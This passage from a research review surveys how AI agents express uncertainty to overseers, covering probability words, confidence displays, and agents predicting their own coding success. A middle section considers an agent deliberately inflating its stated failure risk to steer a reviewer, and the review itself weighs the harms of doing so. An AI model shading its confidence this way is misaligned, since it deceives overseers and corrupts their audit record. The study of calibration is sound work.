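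A writer who has more precise information can narrow the range. In their 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues gave one group the IPCC's full ranges and another group narrower ones. For "very likely", readers who saw the narrower range gave intervals about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for those who saw the full range. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the official range as a default that authors narrow when the evidence allows.

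### Why one word has many readings

The word "likely" has no exact boundaries. Most people would use it for a 70% chance and few for 45%, while many would hesitate at 88%. Psychologists describe this vagueness with a membership function, which scores each probability from 0, if the word does not fit it at all, to 1, if the word fits it perfectly.

Wintle and colleagues used about 800 people's lowest, best and highest estimates for each term to build simple membership functions, which score from 0 to 1 how well a probability fits a term. Suppose someone's estimates for "likely" are 60%, 70% and 90%. The score rises in a straight line from 0 at 60% to 1 at 70%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 90%, passing 0.5 at 80%. If the same person gives 70%, 90% and 100% for "very likely", that term's score is also 0.5 at 80%. The lines cross there, so 80% is this person's natural boundary between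 the two terms.

Researchers can base a probability lexicon on usage, instead of on agreement among officials, by averaging these functions across many people and finding where neighbouring terms cross. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) presents such lexicons for both fields. The boundaries for the climate terms were based on Americans' everyday meanings and tested on answers from Australia and the United Kingdom. According to Budescu, about 40% of those answers agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Redrawing the boundaries therefore helped about as much as putting ranges in the text had in the international survey.

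But a lexicon based on usage is less precise at the extremes, where precision may matter most. People read extreme terms as less extreme than institutions intend, so the range for "very likely" has to extend further towards the middle, and no common phrase reliably means 99% or more. For an agent with access to a customer database, a 1% chance of deleting it and a 0.01% chance call for different precautions, but both are "exceptionally unlikely" in the IPCC's vocabulary, so the agent would have to give a number to distinguish them.

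The description of an event can be as vague as the probability attached to it. Budescu and colleagues found that readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold days than in one about a sea-level rise of four metres, and suggested that the vagueness of the first event might be one reason. They advise writers to define an event precisely before giving its probability.

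### What a word conveys besides a probability

Two phrases can suggest similar probabilities and still direct a reader's attention differently. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues had 301 people in the United Kingdom read forecasts of climate events. On average, the participants took "unlikely" to mean 19% and "a small possibility" to mean 15%. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. After "unlikely", 91% chose a reason why the area would not flood, such as its distance from the river, compared with 21% after "a small possibility".

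Psychologists call this property directionality. It can make a probability sound like a recommendation the writer didn't intend. Suppose a reviewer checks any patch with more than a 10% chance of failure. "This is unlikely to break the payment page" and "there is a small chance that this breaks the payment page" both describe a risk above that threshold, but the first sounds like advice not to check. In research that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people had given the two phrases the same probability.

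Negative words can also make a claim sound less well supported. In a second experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, with 481 people, 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". When asked to match the phrases to a graph of sea-level projections, 60% matched "unlikely" to a rise that no model had projected, while 11% did so for "a small possibility".

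Replacing words with numbers does not remove directionality. In another of their experiments, with 802 people, a "10-33%" chance of strong warming drew attention to the possibility that it would happen, much as "a small probability" did. Participants were about equally concerned about climate change whichever wording they saw, so a shift in attention does not always change how worried people are.

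Budescu and colleagues cite evidence that writers and readers interpret probability words differently, and that their interpretations vary with how serious the event is. This can make any fixed scale misleading, because it uses the same word for a given probability however serious the event. Suppose forecasters use stronger words for more serious dangers, calling a 10% chance of a hurricane "quite possible" but a 10% chance of light snow "unlikely". Their readers will learn to discount words about disasters. If an agent then uses the same word for every 10% risk, those readers may underestimate the risk when it warns them about lost data.

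Politeness can instead lead readers to assume a higher probability than a word would otherwise suggest. A doctor who says that a tumour is "possibly" malignant may be expressing doubt or breaking bad news gently, and a patient who suspects the second will think cancer more likely. People who know that developers train chatbots to be agreeable could reasonably read a chatbot's criticism in the same way. A reviewer might take "there may be a small issue here" as tact and treat it as a serious warning. A percentage leaves less room for such guesses, although the reader can still suspect that someone has softened it.

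### Why writers keep using words

On average, people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. One analysis of US National Weather Service tweets found that 99.9% of forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words. Writers find words easier, and many fear that a number will suggest more precision than they have. A vague forecast is also harder to prove wrong. AI developers could therefore draw the wrong conclusion by asking what sounds natural to someone writing a report, since the overseer has to act on it.

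Wintle and colleagues report that analysts in the Canadian intelligence unit whose forecasts had such a good record at first resisted attaching numbers to their judgments, because a figure might look like the result of a scientific calculation. The analysts later got used to using numbers, and their manager reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments themselves.

There are good reasons to use words when nobody has a precise probability. Budescu and colleagues note that climate scientists may disagree widely about an event, and that some sources of uncertainty are hard to measure. A writer can use "likely" to cover a range of expert opinion and warn readers that no single figure summarizes it. An agent changing an unfamiliar kind of program may be in a similar position, and writing "73%" would overstate how much it knows.

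This argument supports giving imprecise estimates, but they need not be in words. Budescu and colleagues suspected that readers' interpretations often varied more than the authors' opinions did. They found it hard to believe that authors who chose "very likely" for a claim about past temperatures meant a probability below 70%, as a quarter of readers assumed. A range such as 40-80% expresses the same uncertainty and shows how large it is. If even a range would be a guess, it is honest to say that there is no basis for an estimate, which the word "possible" leaves unclear.

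### What probability words mean to AI models

The experiments above asked people to interpret words that other people had written. An AI system that writes a report may use those words differently from its reader. In 2024, Belem and colleagues found that language models translate probability words into numbers much as people do (described in Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026). But the models gave the same word a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true, and this effect was much larger than in people. A model that summarises another agent's report could therefore strengthen or weaken the report's hedges without new evidence.

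Petridis and colleagues removed that influence by showing models the words without a statement. They asked 19 models, ten times each, to assign a number to 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

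For most of the other words, models' numbers were also somewhat higher than people's. If a model describes a risk it puts at 25% as "unlikely" and the reader takes that to mean 20%, the reader will underestimate the risk. The same mismatch makes good outcomes sound less likely than the model meant. The upward shift looked about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for this was weak.

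Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers more consistent but did not bring them closer to people's, and it sometimes introduced new errors. GPT-5.4 nano occasionally reversed the scale when explaining "impossible", and in one run put it at 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the question's text would occur in ordinary writing.

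A model that translates probability words into numbers sensibly might still choose those words badly, so Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word or phrase that described it, and then asked separately what number that wording meant. If 43% became "less likely than not", and that phrase became 35%, the error would be 8 percentage points. For comparison, a model that always answered 50% would have an average error of 25 points on numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100.

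Some error is unavoidable if a model has only a few values to choose from. With k evenly spaced values, each stands for an interval 100/k points wide, and numbers in that interval are on average a quarter of its width from the middle. The smallest possible average error is therefore 25/k points. GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, which gives a minimum of 1.7 points, and its actual error was 4.5 points. Four smaller models had errors above 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50%.

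These experiments test vocabulary and do not show that a model is expressing any particular probability when it writes "this fix is likely to work" under a patch. The measured gap between models and people also depends on the human benchmark, which Petridis and colleagues took from a synthesis published in 1990. A newer compilation of human ratings puts "possible" at 46% instead of 37%, which would cut the largest gap from about 14 percentage points to 5.

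### Fitting words to a model's record

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that compilation for *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, a study of how often a model is right when it uses a given word. They took people's average readings of 115 phrases from earlier research and used them to score the hedges in models' answers. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well on some sets of questions and failed to on others. On school mathematics problems, the scores for GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to sound slightly more confident than its right ones.

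Their algorithm, VOCAL, replaces the human meanings with values that it learns from the model's results. The researchers first told each model to work uncertainty phrases into its answers and gave it a list of them. They recorded which phrases each answer contained and whether it was correct. Each phrase starts with an adjustable value between 0 and 1, and the confidence of an answer, c, is the average of the values of its phrases. The algorithm then adjusts the values to minimize the average of

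−ln c for right answers and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones.

This is the logarithmic score applied to words. Suppose "very likely" is the only probability phrase used in 40 answers, of which 30 are right. The average penalty is lowest when the phrase is assigned a value of 0.75, the observed success rate. In this simple case, VOCAL recalibrates a phrase the same way an overseer would recalibrate a percentage.

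Without a correction, a phrase that appears only once would get a value of 0 or 1. VOCAL therefore adds a penalty for each pair of similar phrases, equal to their similarity times the squared difference between their values, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's overall strength. This lets evidence about similar phrases affect a rare phrase's value. However, VOCAL measures similarity by overlap in short sequences of text, so it can treat phrases with opposite meanings, such as "certain" and "not certain", as similar.

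The values learned from about 300 training questions per dataset raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the mathematics problems from 0.41 to about 0.6. In five of six comparisons, VOCAL separated right from wrong answers better than two methods that use token probabilities from a single answer, and its AUROC reached 0.717. It was often competitive with methods that need several answers to each question. Values learned from one model also worked fairly well on others. But an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 still leaves many wrong answers sounding as confident as right ones.

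The values for individual words are much less reliable than these overall results. The following were fitted to GPT-4o's answers to science questions.

| Phrase | Average reading by people | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

Duan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that models and people use these words in fundamentally different ways, but the table supports this only weakly. The value of zero for "likely" probably reflects a few wrong answers, and "very likely" has exactly the same value as seven other phrases, including "because" and "can", which suggests that the data were insufficient to distinguish them. For the older GPT-3.5, "not completely confident" had a value of 0.3% on medical questions and 76% on science questions. The models had also been told to use the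 phrases, so some of the hedges may not have reflected any uncertainty.

An overseer could apply the same idea to a coding agent's past reports, and would need less data if the agent's vocabulary were small. By the formula for random audits, estimating a success rate of 75% to within 10 points takes about 72 patches. If the agent used its terms equally often, seven terms with rates near 75% would require about 500 patches, or five nights' work at 100 patches a night. A vocabulary of 115 phrases would require more than 8,000 patches, or about twelve weeks' work.

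## Studies of how people act on an AI's stated confidence

A reviewer who knows what an AI means by "85% confident" still has to decide whether to merge a patch. To study such decisions, researchers usually show people an AI's answer with some sign of its confidence. They record whether people believe the answer, whether they follow it, and whether their final decision is correct.

After their eight interviews, in which chatbot users gave conflicting meanings to "confidence," Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for games and role-play. But people who checked answers mostly looked them up online or read the sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

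The researchers then showed 5,151 people one screenshot each, in which a chatbot answered a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and some were wrong. Most were marked as high or low confidence with a short label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence beside source icons. The rest had only source icons or no indicator.

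The displays had little effect. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62, about a sixth of a standard deviation apart. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages produced the least initial trust, 0.13 standard deviations below short labels and 0.16 below source icons. People could barely tell the right answers (3.78) from the wrong ones (3.63), so more trust was not necessarily better.

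When people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between displays disappeared, while the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew to 1.9 standard deviations. This is unsurprising, since people who know an answer is wrong no longer need a confidence label. However, trust fell more after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). The experiment recorded first impressions of a static image, and nobody had to act on the answer, so the displays could have larger effects on real decisions.

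### Long explanations and plain statements

People also judge an answer's reliability when it comes with no stated confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' answers with explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People generally overestimated it. The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

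The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers responded to the wording as intended, but they also trusted longer explanations more. The extra text did not help them spot errors, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence. Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the content, so length was one of the few cues they had. A reviewer may be in a similar position when an agent writes four paragraphs about its patch to code the reviewer doesn't know.

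People can rely on a plain statement as much as on an explicit claim of certainty. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people saw trivia questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply. They chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time, both after confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" and after plain ones such as "The answer is". After hedged openings, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. The sample was small and people could judge only by the wording, but the result suggests that an agent that leaves its doubts out of a report will sound sure.

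### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

Hedges make people more cautious about an AI's answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI that was right half the time. For some of these people, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", regardless of whether the answer was right.

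People who saw these first-person hedges agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw no hedges. They were also more accurate, at 73% compared with 64%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI were 74% accurate, which was at least as accurate as any other group.

Hedges placed at random contain no information about which answers are wrong, so the gain must have come from general caution. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged answers. Caution helped because the AI was often wrong and people could look for answers elsewhere.

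The same hedges could lower people's overall accuracy if the AI were right more often. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, the net gain is 8.4(1 − a) − 3.0a, which turns negative when a exceeds about 74%. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong, so their net gain turns negative above about 57%. Both thresholds assume that people would react to a more accurate AI in the same way.

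An AI's hedges are more useful if they appear on the answers it gets wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out and place it. The 210 participants read the exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. In most conditions they could not see the board.

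| What participants saw | Would accept correct moves | Would accept wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

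The experimenters placed the hedges in the third row using their knowledge of which moves were wrong. A real system has to use its own uncertainty, as in the fourth row. On these moves, the AI's stated beliefs distinguished right from wrong no better than chance. Compared with the description alone, its hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of correct moves by 19.

The description helped without any statement of confidence, because it let people compare the AI's choice with the piece they had in mind. A coding agent can allow the same comparison by stating which function it changed, even if it doesn't know whether the change is right.

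### When knowing the AI's confidence improves the joint decision

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions. It is highly confident about 60 of them and gets 54 right. It has low confidence in the other 40 and gets 20 right. Someone who accepts every answer will have 74 right.

Suppose two people each accept the confident answers and replace the other 40 with their own. Ana, who would get 60% of either group right alone, ends up with 54 + 24 = 78 right answers. Ben, who would get 80% of the first group right but only 40% of the second, ends up with 54 + 16 = 70. Ben does better than Ana when they work alone, with 64 right answers to her 60, but he struggles with the same questions as the AI. Although the AI's confidence is equally informative for both, replacing its less confident answers helps Ana and hurts Ben.

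Ben's problem may explain why confidence scores did not improve decisions in the income-guessing experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. Poelitz and colleagues attribute that result to people also struggling with the cases that were hard for the AI. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar on multiple-choice questions. When participants rejected the AI's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the AI's would have been right 39% of the time. In the subset of responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the AI's reliability better but did not answer more questions correctly.

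People can make up for missing knowledge if they have a way to check an answer, as a code reviewer does by running a test. Kim's participants could search the internet, which may be why caution raised their accuracy. But the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues showed that having a way to check does not by itself guarantee a gain.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support, using questions on which the AI was right 60% of the time. In visual puzzles, people working alone were right 25% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to between 54% and 61%, and adding probabilities, a written explanation or a heatmap made no significant difference.

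On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer were right 49% of the time, and those who also saw its probabilities were right 47% of the time. People who saw a written explanation from the AI were right 73% of the time, well above the AI's own accuracy. This may be because readers can check each step of a verbal argument, while explanations of visual patterns or unfamiliar facts give them less to check. Still, people who saw the explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors, and each group had only 20 people.

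A system can also use the AI's confidence to decide whether the AI or a person answers, so that the person doesn't have to weigh it. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI's answer had been final whenever it gave its top choice a much higher probability than the next, and the person had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 70%, compared with 61% when the same people saw the probabilities and decided everything. People would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors but overridden far fewer of its correct answers. The researchers calculated this afterwards from 20 people's responses, so it still needs to be tested with new participants.

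### What people learn from results

An overseer who works with an AI for weeks also sees how often it is right. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its predictions, but that the AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. If an agent has just broken the build three times, stating 95% confidence in its next change will probably not restore a reviewer's trust.

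Zhou and colleagues had people choose, in each of 50 rounds, whether to rely on an AI's answer or look the answer up. After each choice, people found out whether they had chosen well. When the AI's confident answers were always right and its hedged answers were always wrong, people made the right choice 97% of the time. For another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable for the remaining 30, but people made the right choice in only 86% of those rounds. They also relied on hedged answers more often than the first group did, although every hedged answer was wrong.

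A third group saw five correct but hedged answers. They did badly in the early rounds but recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence therefore seems to do more lasting damage than early underconfidence, although each group had only 25 people.

### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people make poor use of an AI's accurate confidence, reporting something else might lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with four tasks, such as dating paintings and recognising cities from photographs. People marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then change their response. They did so only about half the time, even though the advice was usually better than their own judgement.

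The researchers used these responses to model how people react to advice, then searched for the distortion of its confidence that would give the best final answers. They expressed confidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and replaced each value A with

αA + β.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 80% appears as 92%. No confidence appears below 73%. This worsens calibration but does not change discrimination.

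New participants who saw exaggerated confidence were more accurate, on average, than those who saw the original figures. In a British sample, the gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gains tended to be larger where the advice was more accurate, as one would expect if the problem was that people ignored good advice. (The "AI" was in fact the average answer of earlier participants.)

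The case for such shading is that an overseer needs to make a good decision more than they need an accurate number. Suppose a reviewer should check any patch with more than a 20% chance of failure, but usually assumes the chance is 10% and moves only halfway from there to the figure the agent reports. The agent correctly believes that a patch has a 25% chance of failure. If it reports 25%, the reviewer settles on 17.5% and merges the patch unread. If it reports 35%, the reviewer settles on 22.5% and rightly checks the patch.

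Reporting 35% works only until the reviewer notices that patches marked 35% fail 25% of the time. The reviewer will then read 35% as 25%, settle on 17.5% again, and merge the patch. The agent would have to exaggerate more, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, where a sender's exact reports lose credibility. The 35% report can also mislead a colleague who takes numbers at face value and checks only patches marked above 30%.

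An AI that shades its stated confidence to influence readers also has to shade it in the right direction. Vodrahalli and colleagues made advice sound more certain because their participants underused it. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers already overestimated the models' accuracy, and making the models sound more certain could have made that worse. Shading also makes it harder to find the cause of an error. If patches marked as 35% likely to fail actually fail 25% of the time, an auditor can't tell whether the agent misjudged the risk or exaggerated it on purpose.

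The evidence that readers would adjust is indirect. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI, but they had immediate feedback. Vodrahalli's participants had little chance to adapt because they got no feedback on individual questions. Vodrahalli et al. acknowledge this limitation, accept that their method can mislead users, and say it is not ready for practical use. If a team's reviewers underreact to accurate numbers, a simpler option is to apply the checking threshold automatically to an honest report.

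### From lay readers to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were lay people recruited online, often answering questions chosen because they would not know the answers. A professional is more likely to know something the AI doesn't, so displays that failed to improve lay people's decisions could still help an experienced reviewer. The effect of length on trust might also be weaker in someone who can judge the content, although the experiments did not test this. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better than others at telling when the AI was right, but self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of training.

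The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that a standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Such a warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which one to check. The review found more promise in telling people where an AI tends to fail, which improved error detection in three kinds of task. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers finished faster when an AI coding tool highlighted the parts of its code they were likely to need to edit. Both methods direct people's attention to a particular place, which a single confidence percentage for a whole patch cannot do.

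Professionals also work under different conditions. A reviewer sees hundreds of reports from the same agent, so a first impression of one screenshot matters less than the agent's track record. In several of these experiments, the AI was designed to be right only 50-60% of the time. An overseer whose agent is right 95% of the time will see few errors and may stop looking for them. None of the experiments described here measured how a confidence display works after months with such an agent.

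### Agents that stop and ask

An agent can stop and ask a question instead of reporting doubt and carrying on, but this helps only if it notices when it needs to ask. Poelitz and colleagues replayed instructions from the puzzle game to three models. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of them, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%, although all three often chose the wrong piece.

The models held back more often when an instruction was vague. Adding look-alike pieces to the board also caused many more errors, but it barely changed the models' stated uncertainty and generally did not make them hold back more. They tended to choose the wrong look-alike almost as confidently as they had chosen the right piece. By analogy, a coding agent might ask what "fix the form" means, yet edit the wrong one of two similarly named functions without asking.

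Forcing an agent to ask more often would use up the overseer's time. The researchers calculated that a rule flagging the more uncertain half of the models' moves would catch 57-68% of the wrong ones but also flag 41-48% of the correct ones. If a coding agent's uncertainty were equally informative and 30 of its 100 patches were broken, the same rates would produce about 46 to 54 questions. Only 17 to 20 of these would concern broken patches, and a reviewer with time for 30 checks could not answer all the questions.

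Questions that arrive during the work also have to wait for one another. Suppose one overseer supervises a large group of agents, answers their questions in order, and takes five minutes on average. In the standard queueing model, where questions arrive independently and answering times vary randomly, the average wait before the overseer starts on a question is

5r / (1 − r) minutes,

where r is the share of the overseer's time that the questions take up. With eight questions an hour, r is two thirds and the average wait is 10 minutes. With ten an hour it is 25 minutes, and with eleven it is 55. At twelve or more, the queue keeps growing.

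The waits would be longer if questions came in bursts, for example because a shared test server failed and every agent stopped at once. The overseer could answer questions with the same cause together, or start with those that have the largest expected loss, which requires agents to report how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. The team also has to decide in advance what an agent does if nobody replies. Waiting leaves the work unfinished, but if the agent goes ahead after a time limit, it acts without an answer in the cases it was unsure about.

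## Tests of whether models can predict their own success

An agent can flag the right patches or stop at the right moment only if it can tell when it is likely to fail. Early tests of this ability used single questions with known answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that language models could often predict which questions they would get right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

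Fixing a bug takes many more steps than answering a question. An agent has to find the right part of the program, work out the cause and write a change that breaks nothing else, and the patch fails if any of these steps goes wrong. A model's ability to predict whether it will answer trivia questions correctly is therefore weak evidence that it can predict whether its patches will work.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

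Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success at three stages of their 100 programming tasks. Before the work, an agent read the task and explored the code but could not change or run anything. During the work, they asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, another agent read the finished patch and, in one variant, had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The estimates always came from the same model that did the work.

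| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

A reviewer would have had better probabilities by using each model's success rate instead of the estimates it made before and after the work. Assigning every GPT patch a 35% chance of success, the model's overall rate, gives a Brier score of 0.23, while GPT's own estimates scored 0.40 after the work and 0.31 after a search for bugs. Using the success rate also gives better scores for the other two models. However, the reviewer would need a record of past results to know that rate.

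The models' confidence estimates fell as they worked, but the drop did little to distinguish successes from failures. Claude's confidence dropped on 97% of tasks, and it dropped more on those it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). An overseer who stopped Claude whenever its confidence fell sharply would have stopped successful attempts at least as often as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its estimates were no better than chance at separating successes from failures early on but reached an AUROC of 0.64 by the halfway point.

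Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the estimates either. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the patch did, with AUROCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewing agent gives higher estimates when a patch looks plausible. In a browser dark-mode task, the agent that estimated before the work gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting would be hard to guess. The agent that saw the patch called the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

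None of the estimating agents could run the tests, because the researchers didn't want them to see the results. Deployed agents can usually run some tests, and an estimate based on test results might be much better than one based on reading code.

### Looking for bugs, or rescaling the numbers

An agent told to check whether a patch is correct tends to list the patch's good features. Kaddour and colleagues instead told the agent to find problems. In one case, an ordinary reviewing agent gave a patch that added one line to a library catalogue an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting agent noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output and gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail. In a case like this, the agent also gives the human reviewer a specific fault to look for, which is more useful than a lower number.

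Across all 100 tasks, this prompt reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. But lowering an overconfident model's confidence improves calibration even if the agent has found nothing. The researchers therefore compared how far confidence fell on working and broken patches to tell whether the search had added information.

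GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones. The search had therefore shifted the numbers down without making them any better at identifying the broken patches, and simple arithmetic can do that. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces each stated probability s with

1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b))),

where a and b are the values that best fit past outcomes. This reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

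That 0.01 probably makes the method look better than it is, since the paper doesn't mention testing the fitted curve on separate tasks. The rescaled numbers are also of little use for judging individual patches, because a good fit has to put most of the numbers fairly near 35%.

Looking for bugs may have helped the other two models tell broken patches from working ones. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on broken patches and 8 on working ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 and 5 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. A team with a good record of an agent's results can try both methods together, using the search to find faults and the record to correct the agent's confidence estimates. If the model or the kind of task is new, the team has no such record and can use only the search.

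Asking models from several companies to predict success is a limited safeguard, because they can agree and still be wrong. Before starting work, all three models agreed on whether they would succeed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

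### Contracts that cost money to fail

An agent that overstates its chances of success could still make sensible choices if it acted more cautiously than its estimates would justify. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models do this, using simulated work contracts. A model saw nine programming tasks one at a time. For each, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it learned the result of each accepted contract before it saw the next task.

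The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, adjusting the set slightly for two models released later. They used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts were solvable. On average, a model that accepted every contract or none would make no profit, while one that predicted its own success perfectly would make $4.50 over nine contracts.

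Each model tended to accept contracts when its stated confidence was above some level and decline them when it was below. But the models were overconfident, so they accepted too many. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. After eight contracts, every model still predicted that it would succeed on more than half of the tasks.

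Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model earns $1 for each task it accepts and solves, and loses $1 for each it accepts and fails. It gives a 90% chance of success to 60 tasks, of which it can solve 40, and a 70% chance to another 40, of which it can solve 10. If it accepts every task above 50%, it takes all 100 and breaks even. If after some failures it learns to accept only tasks above 80%, it earns $40 and loses $20, although its estimates haven't changed.

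Someone who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. The models wanted better odds, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as aversion to risk. Let u(w) be the value that a model places on having w dollars. At its threshold t, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If the threshold is 70% at zero dollars, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as winning one.

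This calculation assumes that the models acted on the probabilities they stated. A model that weighs gains and losses equally, but treats its own 70% as if it meant 50%, would make the same choices. This is plausible because the instructions described accepting a contract and failing as overconfidence. An overseer could therefore learn more by asking an agent not only how likely it is to succeed at a task, but also whether it would take the task at given stakes.

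In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models working on 499 longer programming tasks to predict after every action whether they would succeed. They told the models that the accuracy of the estimates mattered, not whether the model solved the task. All ten were still overconfident. Only four were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than after the first step, and models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

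The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas the Claude model that Kaddour and colleagues tested grew less confident. The wording of the questions may have contributed to this difference, though the models and tasks also differed. Kaddour and colleagues asked about signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues gave only the number of actions used so far and asked for an estimate. Before treating a mid-task drop in confidence as a warning, an overseer would need to check that such drops preceded failure in earlier runs with the same prompt.

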